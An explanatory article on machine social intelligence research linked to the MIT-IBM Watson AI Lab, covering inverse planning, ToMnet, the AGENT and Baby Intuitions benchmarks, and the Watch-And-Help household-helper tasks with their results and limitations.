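# The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's research on machine social intelligence and theory of mind

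## The laboratory and the idea of inferring goals from actions

MIT and IBM jointly ran the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab from 2017 to 2026. Some of its research dealt with machine social intelligence, roughly the ability of a computer system to watch someone act, infer that person's goal, and use what it has inferred. Around 2020, researchers at the lab and others connected to it built two tests of this ability. In AGENT, a model watches short animations and judges which behaviour is surprising. In Watch-And-Help, a simulated helper watches someone do a household task once, then assists with the same task in a different home. Both tests draw on an older idea from cognitive science, that people make sense of an action by asking which goal would make it reasonable.

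### What belonged to the lab

IBM paid for the launch of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in 2017 and placed its own researchers on the MIT campus. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, David Cox, the lab's first IBM director, credits the collaboration's success to that presence and a ten-year commitment. By its own count, the lab funded more than 210 projects, which led to over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles. On 29 April 2026, IBM and MIT launched its successor, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which continues the AI research and adds quantum computing, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). Cox and his MIT counterpart, Aude Oliva, stayed on to lead the new lab.

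*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) was the lab's work. Three of the nine researchers listed the lab as their affiliation, the group thanked it for funding, and the lab's website has a page for the project. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) is less closely tied to the lab. Its researchers listed MIT, ETH Zurich, the University of Toronto, the chip company NVIDIA and the Vector Institute as their affiliations, and none listed the lab. The connection is that Tianmin Shu and Joshua Tenenbaum worked on both projects, so it is more accurate to call *Watch-And-Help* MIT research by people who also worked with the lab than to call it the lab's research.

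Machine Common Sense, a programme of the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, also funded AGENT. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) reported that the programme was planned to last four years. According to DARPA's *Machine Common Sense*, it had two strands. In one, a system would learn from experience, as a child does, about objects, agents and places. In the other, a system would learn everyday facts by reading the web. AGENT fits the first strand, and IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) presents it as part of IBM's project with DARPA.

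Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, supervised the doctoral thesis that developed the theory described below and is an author of both tests. Shu, then also at MIT, led AGENT and was the second author of Watch-And-Help. Antonio Torralba of MIT was the senior author of Watch-And-Help. He also advised the doctoral thesis of its first author, *VirtualHome* (Puig Fernández, 2023), on the household simulator of that name. Dan Gutfreund, Chuang Gan and Abhishek Bhandwaldar were the lab's researchers on AGENT. Gan had earlier led the work on the 3D simulator that produced AGENT's animations. Tomer Ullman and Elizabeth Spelke, both of Harvard, also worked on AGENT. Ullman had already worked with Tenenbaum on models of how people read each other's goals. Spelke, a developmental psychologist, has argued that infants are born with a few systems of "core knowledge", one of them for reasoning about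 agents and their actions. These are the affiliations the researchers gave in 2021.

### Theory of mind and the recognition of actions

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and preferences to others and to predict their actions from them. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) traces the term to a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on whether chimpanzees reason this way. Discussion of that paper led to a stricter test, which is now standard. Sally puts her marble in a box and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a basket. The child being tested must say where Sally will look when she comes back. Three-year-olds mostly answer "the basket", where the marble is, while children of four or five begin to answer "the box". The test is a good one because a child who relies only on what she herself knows about the marble's location gets it wrong.

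Recognising an action is different from inferring its goal, and in some ways easier. MIT (2018) described a lab project under Oliva and Gutfreund on getting computers to see that a door, a book and a pair of curtains are all "opening". A system that does this well can name what is happening without being able to explain why. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the example of someone who opens a door, looks inside, closes it and turns around. An action recogniser could label all four movements correctly. A human observer also infers that the person was looking for something, expected to find it there, and didn't. The movements themselves don't show any of this, and the person could have pursued the same goal in another way, such as by asking a colleague.

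### Running a planner backwards

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compare inferring a goal from actions to vision. Computer graphics goes from a scene to an image, and vision goes from the image back to the scene. Similarly, planning goes from a goal to a series of actions, and an observer must infer the goal from the actions. This is inverse planning, and it needs three ingredients.

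The first is a prior, which gives the probability of each possible goal before the person has done anything. In a kitchen at eight in the morning, for example, wanting coffee is more probable than wanting wine.

The next component is a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. In the 2009 work, each step through a maze carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. The planner allows for departures from that path by giving every available action a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where an action's value is higher when reaching the goal that way incurs a smaller total penalty. β is the rationality parameter. When it is large, the agent almost always picks the best action, and when it is zero, the agent picks at random.

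Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In words, the more likely someone with a given goal would have been to act as this person did, the more probable that goal becomes. The environment appears in every term because the meaning of a movement can depend on the surroundings. Walking around a wall reveals a good deal about a person's goal if they could have gone through a gap instead, but little if there was no other way past.

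Suppose a person stands in a corridor with a cup to her left and a book to her right, and an observer starts with even odds on which one she wants. A step towards the goal is worth +1 and a step away from it −1. (A real planner would compute about the same gap of 2, since a step the wrong way adds one step to the route and undoing it adds another.) With β = 1, the probability that she steps left is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹), or 0.88, if she wants the cup, and 0.12 if she wants the book. After she steps left, the probability that she wants the cup is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88, because the prior odds were even. Each step left multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a second one raises the probability to 0.98.

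| What the observer sees | P(cup) with β = 1 | P(cup) with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One step left | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Two steps left | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Four steps left | above 0.99 | 0.88 |
| One step left, one step right | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The person moves identically in both columns, and only the observer's assumption about how reliable she is differs. At β = 0.25, the observer needs four steps to learn what one step gave at β = 1. The prior also matters. If the observer had begun with odds of nine to one in favour of the book, one step left at β = 1 would have raised the probability of "cup" only to 0.45. The observer can also use the inferred goal to predict her next step. After one step left from even odds, the chance that she steps left again is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79.

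The last row of the table looks wrong, or at least different from what most people would conclude. Someone who goes left and then turns right has probably changed her mind, but the simple model cannot represent that because it allows each agent only one fixed goal.

### How well it matches human judgement

In 2009, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a small circle moving through a maze with three marked goals. They stopped each animation partway, asked how likely each goal was, and compared the answers with several versions of their model for inferring goals. The version with one fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgements. A version in which the agent may have a subgoal on the way reached 0.93, and one in which the goal can change midway reached 0.97.

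The fixed-goal model fit best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. Because the fixed-goal model allowed only one goal, it could account for detours only as noise, and its lower β implied far less rational agents. How irrational someone looks therefore depends on which goals the observer considers.

Inverse planning's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's judgments, but a simpler rule, which ignores the rest of the path and picks whichever object the agent has just moved towards, reached 0.96 in the same experiment. The two approaches agree in most trials because the last move makes the goal clear. They differ when the latest steps are ambiguous and the earlier ones are not, for instance when an agent has gone around a wall that had a gap in it. An agent that wanted the object straight behind the gap would have gone through. People and the planning models used that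 earlier evidence, which the last-move rule could not do. The support for inverse planning in this experiment therefore comes from a fairly small set of trials, though it also outperformed the rule in a second experiment, where people judged the goal in hindsight (0.95 against 0.91).

The 2009 model also assumed that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. Baker and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2017. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A second parking spot is hidden behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and wrongly believed a Mexican truck might be parked around the corner, although there is no such truck in the scene.

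To reproduce this, the model has to infer beliefs and desires together. It calculates what the student can see from each position, updates his beliefs accordingly, and gives each next step a probability under those beliefs and a given ranking of the trucks. It then applies Bayes' rule to every combination of ranking and initial belief. Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are had a correlation of 0.72 for desires and none for beliefs. Removing the model's penalty for walking worsened the fit similarly, because without it a detour is no evidence of how much the student wanted what he hoped to find.

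A simple rule again did better than one might expect. It used only the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the data, and matched the full model on beliefs (0.77), though it did much worse on desires (0.62). The difference was clearer in a follow-up experiment, where people saw only the student's path and had to work out where three unseen food carts stood. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement rule reached 0.61.

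All these figures measure agreement with human observers, which is what a psychologist wants to know, but a machine could agree with human observers and still be wrong about the person it is observing. The 2017 comparison also left out five of the original 78 scenarios because the agent's behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent. That is a reasonable choice for studying how people explain sensible behaviour, but it means the good fit covers only behaviour the theory could explain.

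### Learning to predict instead

Inverse planning requires someone to specify the possible goals, the costs, the physics of the environment and a planner, and it quickly becomes computationally demanding. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, though good approximations exist. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, working mostly at DeepMind, instead built a neural network, the ToMnet, that watches many agents and learns to predict what they do next. It contains no planner and does not assume that agents are rational.

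The network has three parts. The first condenses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that summarizes its character. The second does the same for the agent's actions so far in the current episode, to approximate its present state of mind. The third uses both summaries and the current scene to predict the agent's next action and other outcomes, such as which object it will take. The researchers trained all three parts together on many different agents so that the network would learn to characterize a new agent from a few observations.

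The first ToMnet experiment was deliberately simple. Each agent moved at random in a small grid world, but with its own fixed preferences among the possible moves. Given a few moves by a new agent, the network made predictions close to those of an ideal Bayesian calculation. It also learned something very like β, since one observed move affected its predictions more if it had been trained on agents that nearly always repeat themselves than if it had been trained on erratic ones. In later experiments the network learned to infer the goals of agents that plan, and it passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the approach to teams, where each agent's behaviour depends on who is watching and what the watcher does.

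The two methods could give the same answer in the corridor. A ToMnet trained on enough corridors would also learn that a step left means the person wants the cup, without anyone specifying how much effort a step takes. The methods should differ when the corridor changes. If a low wall blocks the way to the cup, the planner can recompute what a person who wants the cup would do, since it has a model of walls and of effort. The network depends on its training having covered something similar. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested theirs in grid worlds generated in the same way as those it had learned from, which leaves open how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. Shu and colleagues built AGENT partly to find out, and tested a descendant of each method on it.

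## Judging surprising behaviour: the AGENT benchmark

AGENT's 3D animations show a simple shape, the agent, moving to an object past walls, ramps, gaps and other obstacles. Shu and colleagues drew on research on babies for both the idea of testing for surprise and the four kinds of situation in the animations.

### How a surprise test works

A baby cannot say what she expects, but she tends to look longer at things she didn't expect. Researchers therefore show her some behaviour repeatedly, then time how long she looks at expected and unexpected continuations.

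Babies also look longer at things that merely look new, so the researchers have to choose the continuations carefully. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues explain in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that the unexpected continuation usually looks much like what the baby has already seen but makes no sense, while the expected one looks different but makes sense. A baby who reacts only to appearances should look longer at the expected continuation. If she looks longer at the unexpected one, she has probably picked up something about why the agent acted as it did.

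The same method works on a computer model. A model has no looking time to measure, so it outputs a number for how surprising each video is.

### The infant studies behind the four scenarios

AGENT's goal-preference scenario derives from a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys, for example a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. In some trials the hand reached for the ball in its new place, and in others it reached to the left as before and took the bear. The infants looked longer when it took the bear, even though they had seen that movement before, which suggests that they had associated the reach with the toy rather than the place. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm, rather than a hand, touched the toy.

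In AGENT's version, the agent chooses between two objects, then later chooses again in a new layout. The surprising outcome is that it chooses the other object the second time. Shu and colleagues also varied how hard each object is to reach. In some trials the agent initially makes an extra effort to reach the object it prefers, and in some the preferred object is easier to reach in the second choice.

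The action-efficiency scenario comes from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995). Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle made its usual jump than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes a control experiment in which the obstacle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump never had a purpose. Infants who watched this version did not look longer at the jump afterwards. They seem to expect efficiency only from something whose earlier behaviour made sense.

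AGENT has five variations on this. The obstacle may disappear, move out of the way, shrink, or be replaced by a different kind. In the fifth, something solid now blocks the agent's old path.

An observer can also reason in the other direction, inferring a hidden obstacle from an odd movement. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, tested this by placing a screen in front of the area a ball jumped over. Removing the screen revealed either an obstacle or empty space. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the empty space, but nine-month-olds did not. The empty space is physically possible, and is odd only because it leaves the jump without a reason. AGENT's unobserved-constraints scenario includes this case and a harder one, in which the agent's path turns out to have been inefficient for the scene.

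### Inferring how much an agent wants something

The cost-reward scenario needs some arithmetic. It is based on Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*. All four of the researchers on that study later worked on AGENT. They assumed that an observer treats an agent as maximising utility, which is the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there:

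U = R − C

Suppose that jumping a low wall takes 1 unit of effort, a medium wall 3 and a high wall 5, and that the agent jumps only when the reward, measured in the same units, is greater than the effort. The agent jumps the medium wall to reach object A but turns back at the high one, so A is worth more than 3 and at most 5 to it. It jumps the low wall to reach object B but turns back at the medium one, so B is worth more than 1 and at most 3. If both objects are then placed at the same distance with no walls in the way, the agent should choose A, because A is worth more to it than B.

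The observer has learned a range for each object, which isn't always enough to predict the agent's choice. If A is now behind the medium wall and B behind the low one, going to A and going to B are each worth somewhere between 0 and 2, so she can't predict which one the agent will choose. AGENT avoids cases like this. In its test videos, the two objects take equal effort to reach or the preferred one takes less, so there is always a right answer.

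Liu and colleagues tested 80 ten-month-olds with walls of different heights, ramps of different steepness and gaps of different widths. The agent approached each target equally often and refused each equally often, so infants could not work out its preference by counting. The infants looked for 27.0 seconds on average when the agent then chose the target it had made less effort for, and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. The difference was moderate but appeared in all three experiments. Crossing a gap involves no climbing, so an infant who had learned only that agents climb higher for better things could not have used that rule to work out the agent's preference from the gaps.

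### The dataset and the score

The dataset has 8,400 videos according to the final paper, but 9,240 according to the paper's first version and Shu and colleagues' conference poster. The videos make up 3,360 trials, with 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. Along with the images, the researchers supply depth measurements and the exact 3D position of everything in each scene.

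Every training video shows expected behaviour, so a model cannot learn to identify surprising videos by what they have in common. It has to learn how agents normally behave and detect departures from that, which is roughly what the infants have to do too.

To score a model, the researchers take surprising and expected videos that follow the same opening and compare the model's ratings for every possible pair:

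accuracy = (pairs in which the surprising video gets the higher rating) / (all pairs)

For example, if a model rates one surprising video at 0.8 and the two expected videos paired with it at 0.3 and 0.9, it orders one of the two pairs correctly and scores 0.5. Guessing would also give 0.5 on average. Only the order counts, so a model that barely distinguishes the two kinds of video can score as well as one that separates them widely.

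The variety of trial types guards against shortcuts. A model that had learned nothing about preferences, and always expected the agent to take the object that is easier to reach, would do perfectly well on two of the four types of goal-preference trial and one of the two types of cost-reward trial, because the preferred object is easier to reach in these. It would fail on the equal-cost trials, where both objects are equally easy to reach and ease of reach can't predict the agent's choice.

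Shu and colleagues also tested models on situations missing from their training. In some tests they left out either a single trial type, such as the one where the obstacle shrinks, or a whole scenario. In others they did the reverse, training a model on only one type or scenario and testing it on the rest. These tests bear most directly on the question the original ToMnet's grid worlds left open.

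### The two models

BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge) combines inverse planning with a physics simulator. It rebuilds the scene in the simulator, plans paths there under different assumptions about how much the agent values each object, and gives more weight to the assumptions that fit the opening videos.

In the example with the walls, an assumed value of 2 for object A would make the simulated agent turn back at the medium wall. The observed agent jumped over it, so 2 fits badly, whereas 4 fits well. When the test video begins, BIPaCK uses the inferred values to plan a path through the new scene. Its surprise rating depends on how far the agent's actual path is from the planned one.

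ToMnet-G predicts the agent's path with neural networks instead of a planner. It represents each scene as a graph, a set of points standing for the agent, the objects and the obstacles. One network turns this graph into a list of numbers, and another processes these lists in order as the video progresses. ToMnet-G combines its summaries of the opening videos into a description of the particular agent in them, much as the original ToMnet did. For the test scene, it predicts a small movement, updates the agent's position and repeats this until it has a whole path. As with the other model, its surprise rating depends on the distance between the predicted path and the actual one.

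### Results

| | Trained on everything | One trial type left out | One scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPaCK | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ToMnet-G | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

A single human rater scores 0.91 on average, and ToMnet-G did about as well when it had seen every type of trial in training. When Shu and colleagues left out the type it would be tested on, the share of pairs it got wrong rose from 10 percent to about 35 percent. BIPaCK's error rate rose from 4 percent to 6 percent.

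ToMnet-G did somewhat better when a whole scenario was left out of training than when only one type was, although the first should be harder. This may be because training on closely related trials can hurt performance. If the preferred object is also the easier one to reach in many of those trials, the network may learn to predict that the agent will choose the easier object, then make the same prediction in trials where it doesn't help.

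BIPaCK scores higher than people, but this doesn't show that it understands agents better, because the score measures agreement with the benchmark's designers. They decided which videos count as surprising, using the principle that agents act efficiently to get what they prefer. A person who scores 0.91 disagrees with the designers about 9 percent of the time, perhaps because she finds another explanation for what the agent did. BIPaCK has the designers' principle built in and doesn't include other explanations.

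### Does a model need to represent planning?

Shu and colleagues conclude that to pass these tests at human level, a model must learn, or have built in, representations of how agents plan and basic knowledge of objects and physics. The results are consistent with this conclusion, but they are weaker evidence for it than the table might suggest.

BIPaCK started with nearly everything that the benchmark tests: a physics simulator, a planner and the assumption that agents weigh rewards against effort, which is how the agents in the expected videos behave. It learned little from the training trials, so leaving some out hardly affected its performance. Its high scores show that this structure is enough for AGENT, but not that it is necessary.

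The evidence for that is the failure of ToMnet-G, a single network trained on 1,920 trials. A different architecture or far more varied training might do better. The researchers allow for this by saying that a network could "acquire" the representations by learning, but this also makes their conclusion hard to refute. If a later network passed every test with trials left out, one could always say that it must have acquired a representation of planning. Checking this would require looking inside the network, or testing whether its predictions change in the right way when a wall gets higher or a gap gets wider.

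Both models also had an easier task than the infants because, in the main experiments, they received the exact position of every object and did not have to find it in an image. TechTalks' *Can AI learn to reason about the world like children?* (2021) points out that a system in the real world must pick out objects against cluttered backgrounds and in changing light. Shu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for BIPaCK in particular, which needs an accurate 3D reconstruction of the scene and a working model of its physics. A planner can be very sensitive to errors in either. If the system places a wall slightly too far to the left, a sensible detour starts to look strange, and the planner cannot detect the mistake.

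The comparison does establish the narrower point that a high score on familiar kinds of trial is poor evidence that a system has worked out why agents do what they do. ToMnet-G reached human level on familiar trials but could not handle unfamiliar ones. Judged only by the first column of the table, the two models look nearly equal.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues at New York University developed a similar benchmark, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), at the same time as AGENT. BIB shows simple shapes moving around a flat grid seen from above. Like AGENT, it tests whether a model predicts that agents will pursue particular objects and do so efficiently. It also covers situations that AGENT does not, including ones where two agents have different preferences, the preferred object is walled in, or the agent must fetch a key to reach its goal. In one task, an agent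 takes pointless detours from the beginning, so an observer has little reason to expect it to be efficient later. Similarly, an inverse planner should use a lower β for this agent.

Gandhi and colleagues describe the differences between AGENT's training and test sets as relatively minor. BIB has a single, harder split, in which a model must handle a new kind of episode by combining what it has learned from several kinds of training episode. If they are right about AGENT, ToMnet-G's drop to 0.65 looks worse, since it came from a fairly small change.

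BIB's other advantage is that it can be given to infants. AGENT's human scores come from adults, so its connection to infants depends on the earlier studies. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed BIB's videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom while an experimenter timed their gaze. In two separate experiments, the infants looked longer when an agent switched to a new object and when an efficient agent kept to a detour it no longer needed. AGENT's first two scenarios rest on the same principles, and it is reassuring that infants' reactions fit them even with such plain animations.

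Results on the other tasks were less clear. The infants did not look reliably longer when a familiar agent switched objects than when a new agent chose the object the first had passed over. When an agent went for the object it did not prefer, they reacted about equally whether or not its preferred object was out of reach. In the larger experiment, there was no reliable difference between unexpected and expected outcomes across all six tasks combined. The infants may not have these expectations yet, or the videos may not have brought them out. Either way, "infant-level" is a less definite standard than it sounds, because a machine that gave the designers' intended answer on every BIB task would be doing something that 11-month-olds did not do.

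Stojnić and colleagues also ran neural networks on the same tasks and found that they failed to capture what the infants knew. The networks were the specialised predictors of the time, trained for this sort of task, so their failure is weak evidence about the large multimodal models that came afterwards.

### Goals without beliefs

An older dispute concerns what the infants themselves are doing. Csibra, who worked on two of the studies behind AGENT, argues that infants could pass these tests without attributing any mental states. They need to relate the action, the end state and the physical surroundings, and to expect the action to be an efficient way of reaching the end state in those surroundings. If we describe the jumping ball as wanting to reach the other ball and believing that there is an obstacle in between, the belief adds nothing to the prediction, because the obstacle really is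 there. The belief would start to matter if the ball were mistaken about the obstacle.

The observer in AGENT may also have to infer the preferences of the agents in its videos, but never needs to suppose that an agent is wrong about something. AGENT therefore tests only part of theory of mind. A model could score 1.0 and still fail the Sally-Anne test, or fail to work out that the student who walks around the corner is looking for a Mexican food truck.

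MMToM-QA (2024), a later benchmark from some of the same researchers, tests reasoning about beliefs, which AGENT leaves out. Instead of rating surprise, models answer questions about what a person believes and what goal she is pursuing, using video and text about her activities at home. To answer correctly, a model has to infer her beliefs and goal together, as in the food-truck experiment.

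## Helping in a simulated home: Watch-And-Help and its successors

Watch-And-Help requires a model to help achieve the goal it infers, whereas the AGENT test only requires it to judge what it watches. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, describes Watch-And-Help as an important benchmark because it tests understanding through collaboration. This also makes the results harder to interpret, since a helper can fail either by inferring the wrong goal or by doing the household tasks poorly.

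### The task

In the Watch stage, the helper sees the main agent complete a household task once. In the Help stage, both start in a different apartment, with the objects in new places, and have 250 steps to reach the same goal. During testing, the helper must infer the goal from the demonstration alone.

A goal is a list of goal predicates with counts, such as:

ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1

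One goal, for example, is to have any two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Each goal has two to eight predicates. The 30 possible predicates cover five activities: setting the table, putting groceries away, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading a book with a snack.

Puig and colleagues built the VirtualHome-Social simulator for Watch-And-Help by extending the earlier VirtualHome so that several agents, including real people, can act at the same time. They reserved two of its seven apartments for testing the helpers. An agent sees only what is in the same room and not inside a closed container, moves at most a metre per step, and has an average of 167 actions to choose from.

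The main measure is speedup:

speedup = (steps the main agent needs alone) / (steps it needs with the helper) − 1

If the main agent needs 120 steps alone and 80 with the helper, the speedup is 120/80 − 1, or 0.5. A helper that halves the number of steps gives a speedup of 1, and one that increases it to 150 gives −0.2.

### The planner that plays the person

In most experiments, a planner controls the main agent. It starts with a list of the objects in the apartment but not their locations, so it treats every possible location as equally likely. If it looks in a cabinet and finds no wine glass, it rules that cabinet out for the glass. At each step, the planner picks one arrangement of the objects that fits what it has seen and searches for a good order for satisfying the goal predicates. It then works backwards from the next predicate to an action it can take immediately, takes that action,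 looks again and replans. The search is short, so the plans are sensible but not always the best.

The strongest helper uses the same kind of planner, with its own view of the apartment. Puig and colleagues compared it with a mixed helper, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) chooses the next predicate and a planner chooses the actions. They also tested a fully learned helper, in which networks do both jobs, and a helper that acts at random.

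A neural network trained on 5,303 other demonstrations with known goals estimates the count for each of the 30 predicates from the demonstration. None of the helpers infers the goal by inverse planning, so Watch-And-Help is closer to the ToMnet than to BIPaCK in how it infers goals.

### Inferring the goal

Precision is the share of predicted predicates that belong to the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's predicates that the network predicts.

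| What the network received | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration, one activity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Only the last state of the demonstration | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The main agent's actions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Full demonstration, two activities combined | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Chance is below 0.1 on both measures, so the network does well on single activities. But the task is fairly easy. The demonstration always ends with the goal achieved, so the last state alone reveals much of it, and a list of actions that includes putting two plates on the table is nearly a description of the goal.

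The result in the last row is more worrying. The goals there combine activities that appeared in training but never together, such as putting groceries away and washing dishes. Puig and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the combinations in its training data. ToMnet-G had a similar problem with unfamiliar trials in AGENT.

### When help makes things worse

Using the inferred goals, the planning helper and the mixed helper both sped up single activities. The planning helper did even better when the researchers gave it the true goal, partly because it could then predict which predicate the main agent would work on next and choose a different one.

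The combined activities went less well. The main agent failed to finish 4.6% of these tasks alone and 11.4% with the planning helper, yet the average speedup was 0.21. A helper can raise the average by saving some time on most tasks, even if it keeps a few from being finished. Suppose it cuts nine tasks out of ten from 100 steps to 75, and the tenth goes from 100 steps to the limit of 250 without being finished. The average speedup is then 0.24. Someone who would rather have the dishes done slowly than not at all might reasonably turn down this helper, so the average speedup isn't enough to judge it by.

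Puig and colleagues also gave the planning helper a random goal. It was still just as good at housework, so it got in the main agent's way. In the example from their conference slides, the main agent's goal is to put a glass and two forks on the table, while the helper's is to put a glass in the dishwasher, and each keeps moving the glass back. Such conflicts arose in 40% of all episodes and in 65% of those that involved putting groceries away or preparing a meal.

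A helper acting at random did less damage because it rarely completed anything, and it sometimes helped by accident. For example, it might open a cabinet while the main agent was looking for wine, so the main agent could see the bottle and stop searching. The average benefit was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.17). The fully learned helper did no better than the random one. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place. It chose its predicates with the same network as the mixed helper, so the problem was in how it carried out the tasks.

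The cabinet example shows that a helper can be useful by changing what the main agent believes, but it can also do harm that way. In another episode, the helper took an apple out of a cabinet, and the main agent later went back there to get it. AGENT leaves out false beliefs, but here they arise as a side effect of two agents sharing a home. The helpers' planners only pursue goal predicates, so they neither try to prevent false beliefs nor deliberately show the main agent where things are.

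### Working with people

To test whether the planner was a fair stand-in for a person, Puig and colleagues had 6 people do 30 of the test tasks alone. The people were slightly faster than the planner, but not significantly so (p = 0.11). Another 8 people watched replays and rated how human the behaviour looked on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the people 3.72 on average and the planner 3.38, also not a significant difference. Some commented that the planner searched rooms in an odd order.

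In the main human experiment, 12 people did 90 trials with one of three helpers: the planning helper, the mixed helper, or the planning helper with a random goal. The helpers ranked in the same order as before, and people's ratings of the helpers' helpfulness and trustworthiness agreed with the objective scores.

The one significant difference was that people succeeded more often than the planner when the helper had a random goal. In one trial, the helper kept trying to put a wine glass in the dishwasher while the person wanted it on the dinner table. The person put everything else on the table first and moved the glass last, whereas the planner, in the same situation, got stuck in a loop with the helper over the glass. The person's approach worked because a task ends as soon as all its predicates are true at once, so the helper had no time to undo the last move.

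Tests with people can hide a helper's mistakes because people partly correct for them. Puig and colleagues suggest that a better helper would notice when the main agent undoes something and revise its inference about that agent's goal.

Samples this small can reveal large effects, such as the difference between a helper that has roughly the right goal and one that keeps undoing people's work, but they can't show that a planner and a person are interchangeable. A p-value of 0.11 with 6 people is quite compatible with a real difference in speed. The 90 trials also aren't independent, because each person did seven or eight of them. Participants received an exact goal and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so the study left out people who haven't yet decided what they want.

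### Helpers that can talk

*Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents Communicative Watch-And-Help, in which agents can send each other messages in ordinary language. The person with the wine glass could use a message to tell the helper to leave the glass alone. Chuang Gan, one of the researchers, listed the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab as an affiliation, so this successor has a more direct link to the lab than the original Watch-And-Help.

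Their helper, CoELA, used the language model GPT-4 to write messages and choose plans. On ten household tasks, the planner from the original challenge needed an average of 111 steps alone, 75 with a copy of itself, and 59 with CoELA. Because of the cost, the researchers ran CoELA only once on each task. Both agents are given the goal from the start in this version, so the result shows how well they divide up work, not how well they infer what someone wants.

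When two AI agents worked together, turning off communication made no significant difference, since every message takes time that an agent could spend on the task. Communication mattered more when CoELA worked with people. In 80 trials with 8 participants, people finished faster when CoELA could talk, and they rated their trust in it at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.7 when it couldn't.

### Helping without a demonstration

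A real assistant would rarely get to watch someone complete the whole task first, so *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) removed the demonstration. In its test, Online Watch-And-Help, the helper has to infer the main agent's goal and help with it while the main agent is still pursuing it. There are 661 possible goals, and the helper may be unsure which objects the main agent needs, how many, or where they should go. Both agents can see the whole apartment, which makes this test easier than the earlier one in that respect.

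The NOPA method returns to inverse planning. A neural network compares the current state of the apartment with the initial one and proposes 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicts what the main agent would do over the next 15 steps. When the main agent acts, NOPA discards every proposal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action. If none are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more. NOPA uses the share of surviving proposals that contain a given predicate as that predicate's probability.

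This is rougher than Bayes' rule in the corridor example, where an unlikely step lowered a goal's probability without eliminating it, but NOPA never has to consider all 661 goals at once. The network quickly proposes goals, and the planner filters out those that don't fit the main agent's actions.

In one episode, the main agent walks towards the dishwasher, which rules out goals involving the apples and salmon nearby. It takes out a fork, so it is probably setting a table. Two steps later it heads for the kitchen table, which also settles the location.

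The helper doesn't have to wait until then. NOPA considers subgoals from the middle of the predicted plans as well as from the final goals, and scores each one roughly like this:

value = p × (steps saved) − (steps the helper needs) − (penalty for disorder)

Here p is the probability that the main agent needs the subgoal, and the steps saved are the main agent's steps to reach it minus the helper's, or zero if the helper would be slower.

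Suppose the main agent has picked up two forks, and half of the surviving proposals involve the kitchen table and half the coffee table. All of them include a moment when the main agent is holding plates. If the main agent would need 30 steps to fetch the plates and the helper could bring them in 10, handing them over has a value of 1 × 20 − 10, or 10, ignoring the penalty for disorder. Putting them on the kitchen table might take the main agent 35 steps and the helper 12, but p is only 0.5, so the value is 0.5 × 23 − 12, or −0.5. Doing nothing scores zero, so the helper should hand over the plates rather than guess at a table. Once the kitchen table is certain, putting the plates there has a value of 11 and becomes the better choice.

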